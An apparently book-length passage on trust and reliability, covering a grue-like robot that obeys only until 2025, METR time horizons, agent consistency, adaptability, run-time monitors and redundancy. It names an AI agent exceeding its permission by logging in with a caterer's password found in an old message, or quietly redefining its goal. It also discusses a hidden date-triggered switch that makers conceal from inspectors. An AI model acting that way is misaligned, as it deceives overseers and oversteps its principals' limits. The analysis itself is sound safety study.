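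Devitt also describes grue things as looking green until the date and blue afterwards. This differs from the definition, which does not require any emerald to change colour. An emerald examined before the date and found green can stay green forever and still be grue. The looser description fits the robot better, since the robot does change.

Goodman argued that we cannot reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since which definitions mention a time depends on the words we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and a matching word, "bleen", would need to mention a time to define "green". He preferred "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more successful predictions.

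Every test of the robot before 2025 fits both the hypothesis that it will always obey and the hypothesis that it will obey only until 2025. More tests of the same kind cannot decide between them, so Devitt is right that the robot's record could not reveal the switch. But while nobody knows of a mechanism that would make emeralds grue, any programmer can write an instruction that waits for a date. An inspector can look for that instruction in the code or set the robot's clock forward. For the robot to pass these tests too, its makers must have hidden the code and given it a way to check the real date. Inspecting code still relies on induction, because the inspector assumes that computers will keep carrying out instructions as they always have, but we have much more evidence for that assumption than one robot's good conduct.

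The robot was not trustworthy even before 2025, because people had given it a lasting place in society and it was never disposed to do what they had entrusted to it. Someone who needed its help for a single afternoon in 2023 could still have relied on it safely. A carton of milk is not bad just because the milk will eventually go sour, since the carton has a use-by date printed on it. If the robot's makers had likewise announced that it would simply stop working in 2025, it might have been trustworthy for a limited period.

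Devitt adds that someone could activate or change such a program remotely. The robot might then contain no harmful instruction today, and no inspection could show that it would be safe next year. Its users would also be relying on whoever could change the program.

### Carrying trustworthiness over to a new domain

Devitt says that extending trustworthiness to a new domain needs an argument, but doesn't say what the argument should be. A good one would explain why the agent succeeded in the old domain and show that the same cause will work in the new one. Suppose a bookkeeper has handled invoices without errors because she checks every total twice. This is a reason to trust her with payroll arithmetic, but payroll also requires knowing tax rules, which her work on invoices never tested.

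If the new domain contains only familiar kinds of case in different proportions, the trustor can keep the agent's old success rate for each kind and weight the rates by the new proportions, as with the courier who moves to a village where it snows more often. For kinds of case that the agent has never met, the trustor has no rates to reuse and needs new trials or some other reason to expect success, such as evidence that the agent adapts well.

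Management research cited by Devitt found that people readily generalise about integrity from one part of a relationship to another, but treat competence as more specific. Generalising about integrity is often sensible, since someone who is honest about invoices will probably be honest about payroll. But the finding is about how people judge, and their judgements can be wrong, as with the treasurer who would steal only a large sum.

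Reputations also lose information as they spread. Devitt says that people who have never dealt with an agent can be justified in trusting it if, and only if, they trust someone who has. This is too strong, because they may have evidence of their own, such as test results, and because a recommendation isn't enough unless it includes its limits. A father may truthfully recommend a babysitter who was excellent with his ten-year-old, but a friend with a newborn needs to know how old the child was.

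Machines that work in simulation often fail in the physical world. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for removing debris from space. The arm has to find a good place to grip an object, then pull it in without a collision. Its developers wrote 20 requirements and tested the arm in simulation and on a physical testbed. In simulation, it seemed to satisfy some requirements that the hardware could not meet. A few physical trials can therefore be more useful than many extra simulated ones.

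A system can perform just as well in a new setting and still not be trustworthy there, because the acceptable failure rate may be lower. Devitt imagines a robot that picks capsicums and drops one in ten. If engineers adapted the same program to lift people out of a boat, it might drop them no more often, but dropping one child in ten would be intolerable.

### How long a task can an AI agent handle?

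METR measures the limits of AI agents by the length of the tasks they can do. Its testers estimate how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They fit a curve to show how an agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%. Both horizons measure how long a human expert would work, not how long the agent runs.

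A model's 50% horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR put this at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Requiring four successes in five instead of one in two therefore shortens the tasks people can entrust to the model by at least four-fifths. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the exact gap is uncertain.

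Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of such gaps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate follows the same formula as the pump's reliability, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it.

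Mythos Preview does not fit this pattern well. If its failure rate were constant, its 80% horizon would imply a 50% horizon of about 9.6 hours. Its actual 50% horizon is longer, so its success rate falls more slowly on long tasks than the formula predicts. Ord has concluded from later analyses that the failure rate of AI agents probably declines as a task goes on. If so, an agent that has got through the first few hours would deserve more confidence for the rest.

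Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that the curve cannot show this, just as the recruits' falling rate of mistakes did not show that anyone had improved. If some tasks are harder than others of the same length, the harder ones cause most of the failures on short tasks and the easier ones keep the success rate up on long tasks, even if the failure rate within each task is constant. Zhao proves that when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it seems to be for Mythos Preview, the type of curve METR uses is compatible with a constant, falling or rising failure rate within tasks.

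Running the same task repeatedly helps show how much chance affects the outcome. Two runs will always agree if agents always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others, but will often differ if chance plays a large part. Zhao's reanalysis of METR's repeated runs gave evidence against a falling average failure rate for five leading models in an older dataset, but in the newer one the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The conclusion also requires assumptions that can't be tested with these data, and Zhao thinks that settling the matter would take experiments with the same task at several lengths.

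A time horizon applies only to the domain it was measured in. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its researchers found that agents did worse on messier work. The researchers expect horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Changing the tasks within a domain seems to matter less. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, the results changed somewhat but generally stayed within the earlier margins of error.

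*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 runs and found that task length affected some kinds of work more than others. The models' average success rate on a single attempt fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones, but performance hardly fell when the task was to extract structured information. Success on short tasks also did not reliably predict success on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on short tasks, 94.9%, but only 66.7% on very long ones, where three other models each achieved at least 79.8%.

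Nobody has a good estimate of the 99% horizon, although many trustors would need one. METR says estimating it would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. New models also replace old ones before a long record can build up. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, less than three weeks before METR published the figure for Mythos Preview.

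### How consistent are AI agents?

An average success rate does not show whether an agent fails at the same tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used twelve metrics to assess consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The 165 tasks in GAIA required agents to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. The tasks in τ-bench simulated customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only 26 of the 50 because the other 24 contained errors.

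| Property | How they tested it | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Agents often failed at tasks that they could sometimes solve |
| Robustness | Caused faults with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and reworded each instruction in five ways | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task | Confidence came closer to average success, but on GAIA agents got no better at telling their successes from their failures |
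| Safety | Used a language model to look for broken rules and grade the harm | The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

One measure of the consistency of results is the average of (2*p̂* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p̂* is the share of successful runs on each task. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. An agent that succeeds in exactly three runs out of five on every task scores 0.04, although its average success rate is also 60%. A manager could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but she could not safely trust the second with any task. An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so consistency is useful to a trustor only together with accuracy.

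Being able to do something can be very different from doing it dependably. An agent with an 80% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 99.97% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts but only a 33% chance of solving it all five times.

Over the 24 months the models covered, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to attempt a task. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

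These results are limited because the researchers used only two sets of tasks, ran each with a single arrangement of tools, and relied on a language model to judge safety. They also turned off a setting that adds randomness to many models' answers, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent. Combining the measures differently could change the overall score, so the individual results are more informative, especially for someone whose work resembles one set of tasks more than the other.

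How much reliability a trustor needs also depends on whether anyone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person can catch its mistakes, but unacceptable when it acts alone. In Sosa's terms, the person who checks the work is part of the agent's situation. If a company removes that person because the agent has performed well, it changes the conditions under which the agent performed well.

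## Does adaptability make an agent more reliable?

The rescue dog has no track record in avalanches like the one it must dig through, but its handlers still rely on it to find a way. Devitt calls its adaptability a higher-order reliability but doesn't define the phrase. It sounds contradictory at first because people often use "reliable" for things that do the same thing every time and "adaptable" for things that change what they do.

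An example in Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), an early book on how machines and animals regulate themselves, resolves the contradiction. A driver on a winding lane keeps turning the steering wheel, while the car's distance from the edge of the road hardly changes. Whether the driving is constant or varied depends on whether we measure that distance or the movement of the wheel. Similarly, the dog may dig, climb or go round, but its goal of reaching the buried person stays the same.

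An agent therefore has higher-order reliability, for a given end and range of conditions, to the extent that it would achieve that end across the range by adjusting what it does. Suppose that *wᵢ* is the weight of the *i*-th kind of condition, *aᵢ* is the chance that the agent finds a suitable method for it, and *sᵢ* is the chance that this method then works. If unsuitable methods never work, the agent's reliability over the whole range is

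*R* = Σ *wᵢaᵢsᵢ*.

The higher-order part is *aᵢ*, because it measures how well the agent adjusts its own performance. Suppose one dog finds a suitable method in 90% of unfamiliar avalanches and reaches the person in 80% of those, while a stronger but more stubborn dog finds a suitable method in only 60% but reaches the person in 95% of those. The first dog succeeds in 72% of unfamiliar avalanches and the second in 57%. In familiar snow, where both already know what to do, the stronger dog succeeds more often, in 95% of cases compared with 80%.

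Engineers measure reliability under stated conditions, which can include situations that are new to the agent. For example, the trainer of a search dog can specify a range, such as avalanches up to two metres deep on wooded slopes, and test the dog on slopes within that range that she kept out of its training. Success there is evidence that the dog adapts, whereas success on the training slopes is not. It is still little evidence of how the dog would do in a collapsed building.

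### Habit and skill

A dog may sit every time its owner tells it to and ignore everyone else. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, say that its disposition to sit is strong but not robust. Strength is how likely the behaviour is in the right conditions, and robustness is how wide a range those conditions cover. They count a more robust disposition as more reliable. But the extra robustness makes it more reliable only for a trustor who may need the behaviour in the added conditions, and they accept that an owner may not care whether her dog obeys strangers.

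Kasirzadeh and McGeer use Gilbert Ryle's distinction between habits and skills, which he also called intelligent capacities, to explain how an agent can succeed in very different conditions. In a habit, such as tying shoelaces, each performance copies the last, whereas in a skill, such as mountaineering, "one performance is modified by its predecessors". Habits are taught by drill, which consists of repetition, and skills by training, which uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgement. A climber who has only memorised a route is stuck if a rockfall removes a ledge, but a skilled mountaineer looks for another way up.

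Skill requires more than a large repertoire of responses. A chess program with fixed rules can respond to a huge number of positions, but if an opponent finds a strategy that beats it, the same strategy will beat it every time. Kasirzadeh and McGeer find it implausible that a skilled person already contains a response to every situation in which she might use her skill. They propose that she keeps changing. A mountaineer does not yet know how to get past a rockfall she will meet next year, but she is disposed to work it out, and doing so will leave her better prepared for the next one.

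This probably overstates the importance of learning. Ryle's examples of habits include multiplication, yet someone who has learned the method can multiply 4,817 by 36 without having seen the problem before and without learning anything from it. A fixed method can cover endlessly many new cases if they share the same structure. Adaptability matters when the structure changes and the method stops working.

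### How many responses are enough?

Ashby showed that a regulator, meaning anything that keeps an outcome within bounds, needs a minimum number of responses. For example, a press photographer who wants equally sharp and dense negatives of twenty subjects that differ in brightness and distance needs a camera with at least twenty settings.

The proof uses a table with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response, and an outcome in each cell. Assume that no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, so that no outcome appears twice in a column. With *c* columns, each outcome can then appear at most *c* times in the whole table. The regulator has to pick one cell from each of the *r* rows, so it must end up with at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. With nine disturbances and three responses, for instance, it cannot reduce the outcomes to fewer than three. If *V*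 stands for the logarithm of the number of disturbances (*D*), responses (*R*) or outcomes (*O*), the result is

*V*(*O*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*).

Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives his slogan for it, "only variety can destroy variety". The law is a theorem about tables rather than a discovery about machines, so no new invention could overturn it.

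However, its main assumption often fails, as one of Ashby's own exercises shows. A butler expects one of three guests. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B, so two drinks are enough for all three guests. Principia Cybernetica uses the term "buffering" for a reduction in variety that needs no action from the regulator. A wide tyre, for example, crosses grass, gravel and sand without adjustment. A fixed agent can therefore be reliable in varied conditions if its design keeps the variations from affecting its performance.

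A regulator with enough responses can still fail if it chooses the wrong one. Ashby argued that a regulator cannot perform better than its information allows. For example, a photographer with twenty camera settings will still spoil pictures if he cannot judge the light.

### Resilience

Engineers usually discuss these questions using the term "resilience". Laprie (2007), in *Resilience*, defined it as the persistence of dependability when a system faces changes. He defined dependability as the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", which includes properties such as reliability, safety and availability.

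Laprie sorted changes by whether anyone expects them and how long they take. A company knows when it will install a new version of its software and can expect new hardware eventually, but it may have no warning of a new kind of attack. Some changes take seconds, as when a phone moves between networks, and others, such as reorganisations, take years. The avalanche is a fast and largely unforeseen change, so the dog has little time to learn by trial and error.

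On this definition, a system can be resilient without adapting, as long as it stays dependable. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (2011) also requires the system to adjust its functioning before, during or after a disturbance so that it can keep performing as required. The wide tyre could be resilient in Laprie's sense but not in this one. Laprie treated adaptation as one means to resilience, alongside diversity, ease of use, and the ability to verify and evaluate the system. He also pointed out that changes can cause failures, for example when a new component is incompatible with an old one.

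In *Four concepts for resilience*, Woods (2015) found that people used the word "resilience" in four ways. The meanings below follow the summary in Permacomputing's *The Four Concepts Of Resilience*, and the examples are about an electricity supply.

| Concept | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Returning to normal after a disruption | Crews quickly repair fallen lines |
| Robustness | Resisting known disruptions | The poles withstand the usual winter storms |
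| Graceful extensibility | Stretching to cope with surprises | Engineers improvise a route round a flooded substation |
| Sustained adaptability | Remaining able to adapt over many cycles of change | The network can accept new kinds of generator decades later |

Robustness here means resistance to known disruptions, a narrower sense than Kasirzadeh and McGeer's. The rescue dog shows graceful extensibility. A rescue service shows sustained adaptability if it keeps training new dogs and revising its methods as winters change.

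Improving one of Woods' four kinds of resilience can make another worse. Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and are harder to restore after a failure. Someone who wants a more resilient power supply therefore has to choose between fewer power cuts and shorter ones.

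### When is an adaptive system better?

Adaptability can also reduce success in ordinary conditions. Suppose a fixed system succeeds 99% of the time in normal conditions and 20% of the time in novel ones, while an adaptive system succeeds 97% and 80% of the time. The adaptive system may do slightly worse in normal conditions because it sometimes changes a method that was working. If *q* is the share of cases that are novel, the two success rates are

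fixed: 0.99(1 − *q*) + 0.20*q* = 0.99 − 0.79*q*

adaptive: 0.97(1 − *q*) + 0.80*q* = 0.97 − 0.17*q*.

The adaptive system is better when 0.62*q* is greater than 0.02, which means when *q* is above about 3.2%.

| Share of novel cases | Fixed system | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| 1% | 98.2% | 96.8% |
| 3.2% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| 10% | 91.1% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 75.3% | 91.9% |

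The threshold is low because the adaptive system loses only two percentage points in normal conditions and gains sixty in novel ones. But this calculation weights all failures equally. If a failure in novel conditions does ten times as much harm as one in normal conditions, the adaptive system has the lower expected harm once novel cases exceed about 0.33% of all cases. If a failure in normal conditions does ten times as much harm instead, the threshold rises to 25%.

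The two systems may also fail in different ways. A fixed delivery robot that does not recognise its surroundings might stop and call for help, while an adaptive one might guess wrongly and drive into a canal. Suppose each failure costs £100 for the fixed robot and £1,000 for the adaptive one. In a hundred novel cases, the fixed robot's eighty failures would cost £8,000 and the adaptive robot's twenty would cost £20,000. The fixed robot's failures would also cost less in normal conditions, where it fails less often, so it would be the better choice however common novel cases were.

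The calculation also requires estimating *q*, which is hard for conditions that nobody has met. Past experience may be a poor guide, since a fleet of robots could work for years with almost no novel cases and then meet thousands during one flood. The success rates may also change, because if the adaptive system learns from its failures, conditions that were novel this year may be routine next year.

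### Do AI agents adapt?

A direct way to measure adaptability is to keep the task the same and change the conditions. Rabanser and colleagues did this in their 2026 robustness tests and found that AI agents generally coped better with broken tools than with reworded instructions. This is surprising because a human assistant who can work around a broken tool would seldom fail when a request is reworded.

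Kasirzadeh and McGeer describe a similar problem in simpler programs that learn by reinforcement, that is, by trial and error with rewards for success. Such a program may be almost certain to succeed in conditions like those it trained in, yet fail when they change slightly. People find these failures hard to predict because the changes that cause them often wouldn't trouble a person. More advanced programs generalise better, but they may need much more computing power and still perform poorly when conditions differ greatly from their training.

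Rabanser and colleagues' tests show how well agents kept up their performance under fairly mild changes that the researchers chose in advance. The results do not show how the agents would handle a situation that nobody had foreseen. The researchers also did not compare the agents with fixed programs doing the same work, so the tests do not show whether adaptability made the agents more reliable than a simpler system would have been.

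### Prediction and testing

When an agent adapts well, its results become easier to predict but its actions become harder to predict. By Ashby's law, it can reduce the variety of outcomes only by increasing the variety of its own responses, unless buffering reduces the variety of outcomes instead. A search dog's handlers may be confident that it will reach a buried person without knowing where it will dig. Where it digs hardly matters to them, but it could matter to a second team working on the same slope. Similarly, a passenger in a driverless car mainly wants it to arrive, while a cyclist beside it needs to know whether it is about to turn.

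Devitt says that autonomous systems become "more indeterminate over time" because they learn and adapt. Farrell and colleagues report that autonomy makes behaviour harder to predict in safety-critical work, and that engineers have not yet solved the problem of assuring such systems. But a program that stopped learning after its training can also be hard to predict, because it may fail in a slightly unusual condition that nobody thought to test.

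Learning also makes earlier tests less relevant. Suppose an agent has passed 300 tests in a row, which puts an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate. If it changed its method after the 200th test, only the last 100 are direct evidence about the new method, and the bound rises to about 3%. The first 200 are still some evidence about the agent, particularly if it adopted the new method for good reasons. Changes can also undermine safeguards, so *How Resilient is your computer system?* counts a system as resilient only if its mechanisms for staying dependable remain appropriate after a change.

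One remedy is to stop the agent from learning once it has passed its tests. Kasirzadeh and McGeer point out that a trained program, unlike a musician, keeps its abilities without practice, and that its makers can copy it to other machines. Stopping the program's learning keeps the tests relevant, but it also prevents the program from learning from new conditions. The program may still adapt in a more limited way, by varying its actions while the rules that produce them stay the same, much as a driver slows down on ice without acquiring a new skill.

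### Changing the end or exceeding permission

Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, defines autonomy as a system's capacity to achieve a set of goals by its own means while adapting to changes in its environment. A thermostat is automated but not autonomous, because it switches a heater on and off by a fixed rule for a fixed goal. Autonomous systems may be able to adapt much more than their actions, because Sifakis also counts changes in how a system chooses its goals and makes its plans as adaptation.

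Adaptability creates a risk that an agent will change its goal along with its methods. Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to get a caterer to confirm an order by noon, and the caterer doesn't answer emails. The agent could telephone instead, which is the kind of adaptability she wanted. It could find the caterer's password in an old message, log in and confirm the order itself, which goes beyond its permission. Or it could decide that the real aim is to feed the guests, and hire another caterer.

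Hiring another caterer abandons the goal of getting a confirmation but serves the wider goal of providing lunch, so it is unclear whether the agent has changed its goal. Under Shemmer's rule for discretionary circumstances, the answer would depend on what the manager would have wanted. To measure reliability, the manager has to say which goal must stay fixed, because an agent that can redefine its task can always describe what it did as a success.

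She also has to count forbidden methods as failures. If the agent gets a confirmation in 95 cases out of 100 but exceeds its permission in ten of them, it has done what she asked in only 85. Sifakis's model separates critical properties, which a system must never violate, from goals, which it should pursue as well as it can. Permissions belong with the critical properties. Otherwise, a more inventive agent may appear more reliable just because it uses methods that a more careful one would reject.

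### Run-time assurance

Engineers can keep some of the benefits of adaptability by checking a system as it runs and intervening when necessary, which they call run-time assurance. A well-known example is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. An adaptive or otherwise complex controller normally operates the machine. A simple backup controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it is safe. A monitor repeatedly checks the machine's state and switches to the backup before the machine leaves the set of states from which the backup could still keep it safe.

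The monitor has to act before the machine is in danger. If a car is approaching a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If the monitor and brakes take a tenth of a second to respond, the car travels another metre first. The adaptive controller can steer and accelerate while the wall is comfortably more than 11 metres away, but the monitor must trigger the simple controller's braking by 11 metres to avoid a collision.

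This arrangement lets people use a controller they cannot fully predict, because the safety guarantee does not depend on that controller. It resembles switching to a spare, except that the switch can happen even if the adaptive controller has not broken down. Farrell and colleagues describe a related safeguard for drones that inspect underground mines. If a drone loses its signal, it should stop inspecting, retrace its path and land. They also describe a simulated warehouse in which a monitor checks the distance between a ceiling-mounted robot and a human operator. In another of their examples, the robot arm for removing space debris, monitors detected faults that engineers had deliberately introduced. Once a monitor detects a fault, something must still respond to it.

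The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. If ice halves the car's braking deceleration to 2.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 21 metres to stop, and a monitor set for 11 metres acts too late. The simple controller is a fixed system, so it can fail in novel conditions for the same reasons as other fixed systems. Engineers can allow for this by assuming the worst road the car might drive on, but the simple controller will then take over more often.

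Frequent interventions can make a system safer but less useful. In the earlier comparison, the adaptive system succeeded in 80% of novel cases. If the monitor stopped it in half of the cases where it would have succeeded, its success rate would fall to 40%. It would then outperform the fixed system only if novel cases made up more than about 9% of all cases, rather than 3.2%. An AI agent that works with software may also lack a safe state to return to. A car can usually stop, but an agent that stops halfway through transferring a company's records may leave them worse off than before.

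### Kind or cause?

Devitt's claim is correct in one sense of "adaptability" and incorrect in another. If the word means only the capacity to change how one acts, adaptability is a cause that can raise or lower reliability, not a kind of reliability. A dog that leaves an avalanche search to chase a fox has changed its behaviour in response to new conditions, but its handlers cannot rely on it.

If adaptability is the capacity to keep achieving a goal by changing how one acts, it is a kind of reliability, because it is a disposition to succeed across a range of conditions. The handlers count on this disposition, and Devitt is right that it is not a trait separate from reliability. But the more adaptable of two agents can still be less reliable for a particular trustor. An airport whose shuttle runs on a closed track and meets novel conditions in fewer than 3% of journeys might do better with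 the fixed system in the example. Mountain rescuers have much more reason to choose the adaptable dog, because they seldom face two similar avalanches.

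## When does redundancy make a system more reliable?

A rescue service that cannot count on any one dog can send two. Suppose each dog finds the buried person in 90% of searches, and one dog's failures have nothing to do with the other's. Both dogs then fail in only 1% of searches. In general, if a system has *n* parts of reliability *R* that fail independently, and any one of them can do the job alone, the chance that the system fails is

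(1 − *R*)ⁿ.

A third dog would cut the failures to 0.1%. Engineers say such parts are in parallel. Parts are in series if the system needs every one of them, as a chain needs all its links. A system of *n* such parts, each with reliability *R*, has a reliability of only *R*ⁿ. A chain of three links that each hold 90% of the time holds 73% of the time, so extra parts can also make a system less reliable.

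### Majority votes

Searchers know when a dog has succeeded, because they find the person. In many other systems, nobody can tell directly which part is right. A sailor with two clocks that disagree does not know which to believe, but with three she can go by the two that agree. A majority of three is right when all three parts are right, which has probability *R*³, or when exactly two are, which has probability 3*R*²(1 − *R*). The reliability of the vote is therefore

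*R*³ + 3*R*²(1 − *R*) = 3*R*² − 2*R*³.

If three parts fail independently and the system follows their majority vote, parts with a reliability of 0.9 give a system reliability of 0.972. Parts with a reliability of 0.4 give only 0.352, which is worse than one part alone. Voting raises reliability if each part is right more than half the time and lowers it below that threshold.

The component that counts the votes can also fail. With parts of reliability 0.9, voting improves reliability only if the vote counter works more than about 92.6% of the time, since 0.926 × 0.972 is about 0.9. John von Neumann dealt with this problem in a 1956 paper on making reliable machines from unreliable components by making the voting redundant too. In his design, a bundle of wires carries each signal, and many fallible voting components repeatedly correct the wires that disagree with the majority. This works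 only if the components' error rate is low enough.

In the same year, Edward Moore and Claude Shannon published a study of relays, which are electrically operated switches. A relay can fail to close when it should, or close when it should not. Suppose each error happens 10% of the time it could. If two relays are in parallel, current gets through when either closes, so the pair fails to close only 1% of the time but closes wrongly 19% of the time. Putting the two relays in series reverses these figures. Moore and Shannon showed that larger arrangements can reduce both errors. For example, two parallel branches with two relays in series in each fail to close 3.6% of the time and close wrongly 2.0% of the time. The value of a spare part therefore depends on which error it prevents. A second smoke alarm makes a missed fire less likely but a false alarm more likely.

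### Shared causes

All these figures hold only if the parts fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several parts together. Suppose two pumps each fail 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from something that stops both, such as a power cut. The shared cause stops both pumps 0.1% of the time. Each pump also fails from separate causes 0.9% of the time, and these failures coincide 0.0081% of the time. Both pumps are down about 0.108% of the time in total, nearly eleven times as often as if all their failures were independent.

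| Number of pumps | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.1000% |

Adding more than two pumps barely helps, because shared failures keep the chance that all the pumps fail at 0.1% or higher. Halving the number of shared failures, perhaps by giving each pump its own power supply, would lower that chance to about 0.059% with only two pumps.

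Redundancy in aircraft has failed more than once because a single cause affected all the redundant parts. In 1982, ash from an Indonesian volcano stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747, though the crew restarted them and landed. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

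### The 747 and the Space Shuttle

Devitt says that a 747 needs only one of its four engines to fly. This is doubtful as a general claim, because a heavily loaded 747 would gradually lose height on one engine. The number of engines it needs greatly affects the risk of losing too many. Suppose, unrealistically, that each engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, independently of the others. If the aircraft needs one engine, the risk is one in a trillion. If it needs two, the risk is about four in a billion, or 4,000 times higher. But if ash or bad fuel stopped all four engines on one flight in ten million, that risk would be much larger than either of these, and the difference between them would hardly matter.

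The Space Shuttle's four main computers all ran the same program. If a circuit failed in one of them, the other three could outvote it, but a mistake in the program would have affected all four at once. NASA therefore had a different contractor write backup flight software. During launch and landing, a fifth computer ran this software, ready to take over if the other four failed. Devitt's description of the fifth computer as doing non-critical calculations also needs correcting.

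The Space Shuttle's backup computer added a new way for the system to fail. In April 1981, a timing mismatch between the backup and the main computers stopped the countdown to the Shuttle's first flight, and NASA had to postpone the launch by two days.

### Programs written separately

Parts that wear out often fail at different times, even if they are identical. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that redundancy's success against wear does not mean it will work against design mistakes. A program does not wear out, and every copy of it contains the same mistakes. The usual remedy is N-version programming, in which several people or teams write their own programs from the same specification and a voter compares the results.

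Two versions of a program can't produce a majority when they disagree, but the disagreement still warns of an error. Knight and Leveson report that the Airbus A310's flap control system used two programs and disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and any disagreement turned the signals red. Both systems depended on having a safe action to take when the programs disagreed.

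Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already run on several million test cases.

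Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight failed at once. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs.

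Some of the students had made the same mistake in checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Their programs measured the angle at one point and tested whether it was zero, but the students forgot that the angle is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two. One program failed 231 times because of this mistake, and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first failed too. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a poor understanding of geometry, not to the specification, which earlier researchers had already used and helped to correct. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs.

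The students' inexperience does not seem to fully explain the shared faults. Most had worked as programmers for less than a year, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer among them also had several faults in common with others. The experiment covered only one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest. When supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that it tested just one aspect of the method, whether the versions fail independently.

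### Why separate programmers make the same mistakes

People can work independently and still produce programs that do not fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why. Let θ(*x*) be the share of programmers whose programs would fail on input *x*. If we pick two programmers at random, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

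P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, and separately written programs can then be expected to fail together more often than chance would predict.

For example, suppose that 2% of inputs are difficult, that half of all programmers get each one wrong, and that nobody goes wrong on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs on average. Two programs fail together on 0.5% of inputs, fifty times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. A majority vote of three programs fails on half the difficult inputs, or 1% of all inputs, so it is no more reliable than a single program.

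Eckhardt and Lee also asked whether adding versions always helps. It can make a system less reliable if most programmers get the hard inputs wrong. Suppose 60% of programs fail on each input in a difficult 1%, and 1% of programs fail on each of the others. A single program then fails on 1.59% of inputs on average, and a majority vote of three fails on 0.68%. As more versions are added, the vote becomes nearly perfect on easy inputs but increasingly likely to be wrong on hard ones, so the overall failure rate rises again, towards 1%.

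Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to programmers who deliberately use different methods. If θ_A and θ_B are the shares who would fail on an input using methods *A* and *B*, the chance that one program of each kind fails is

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A)(mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

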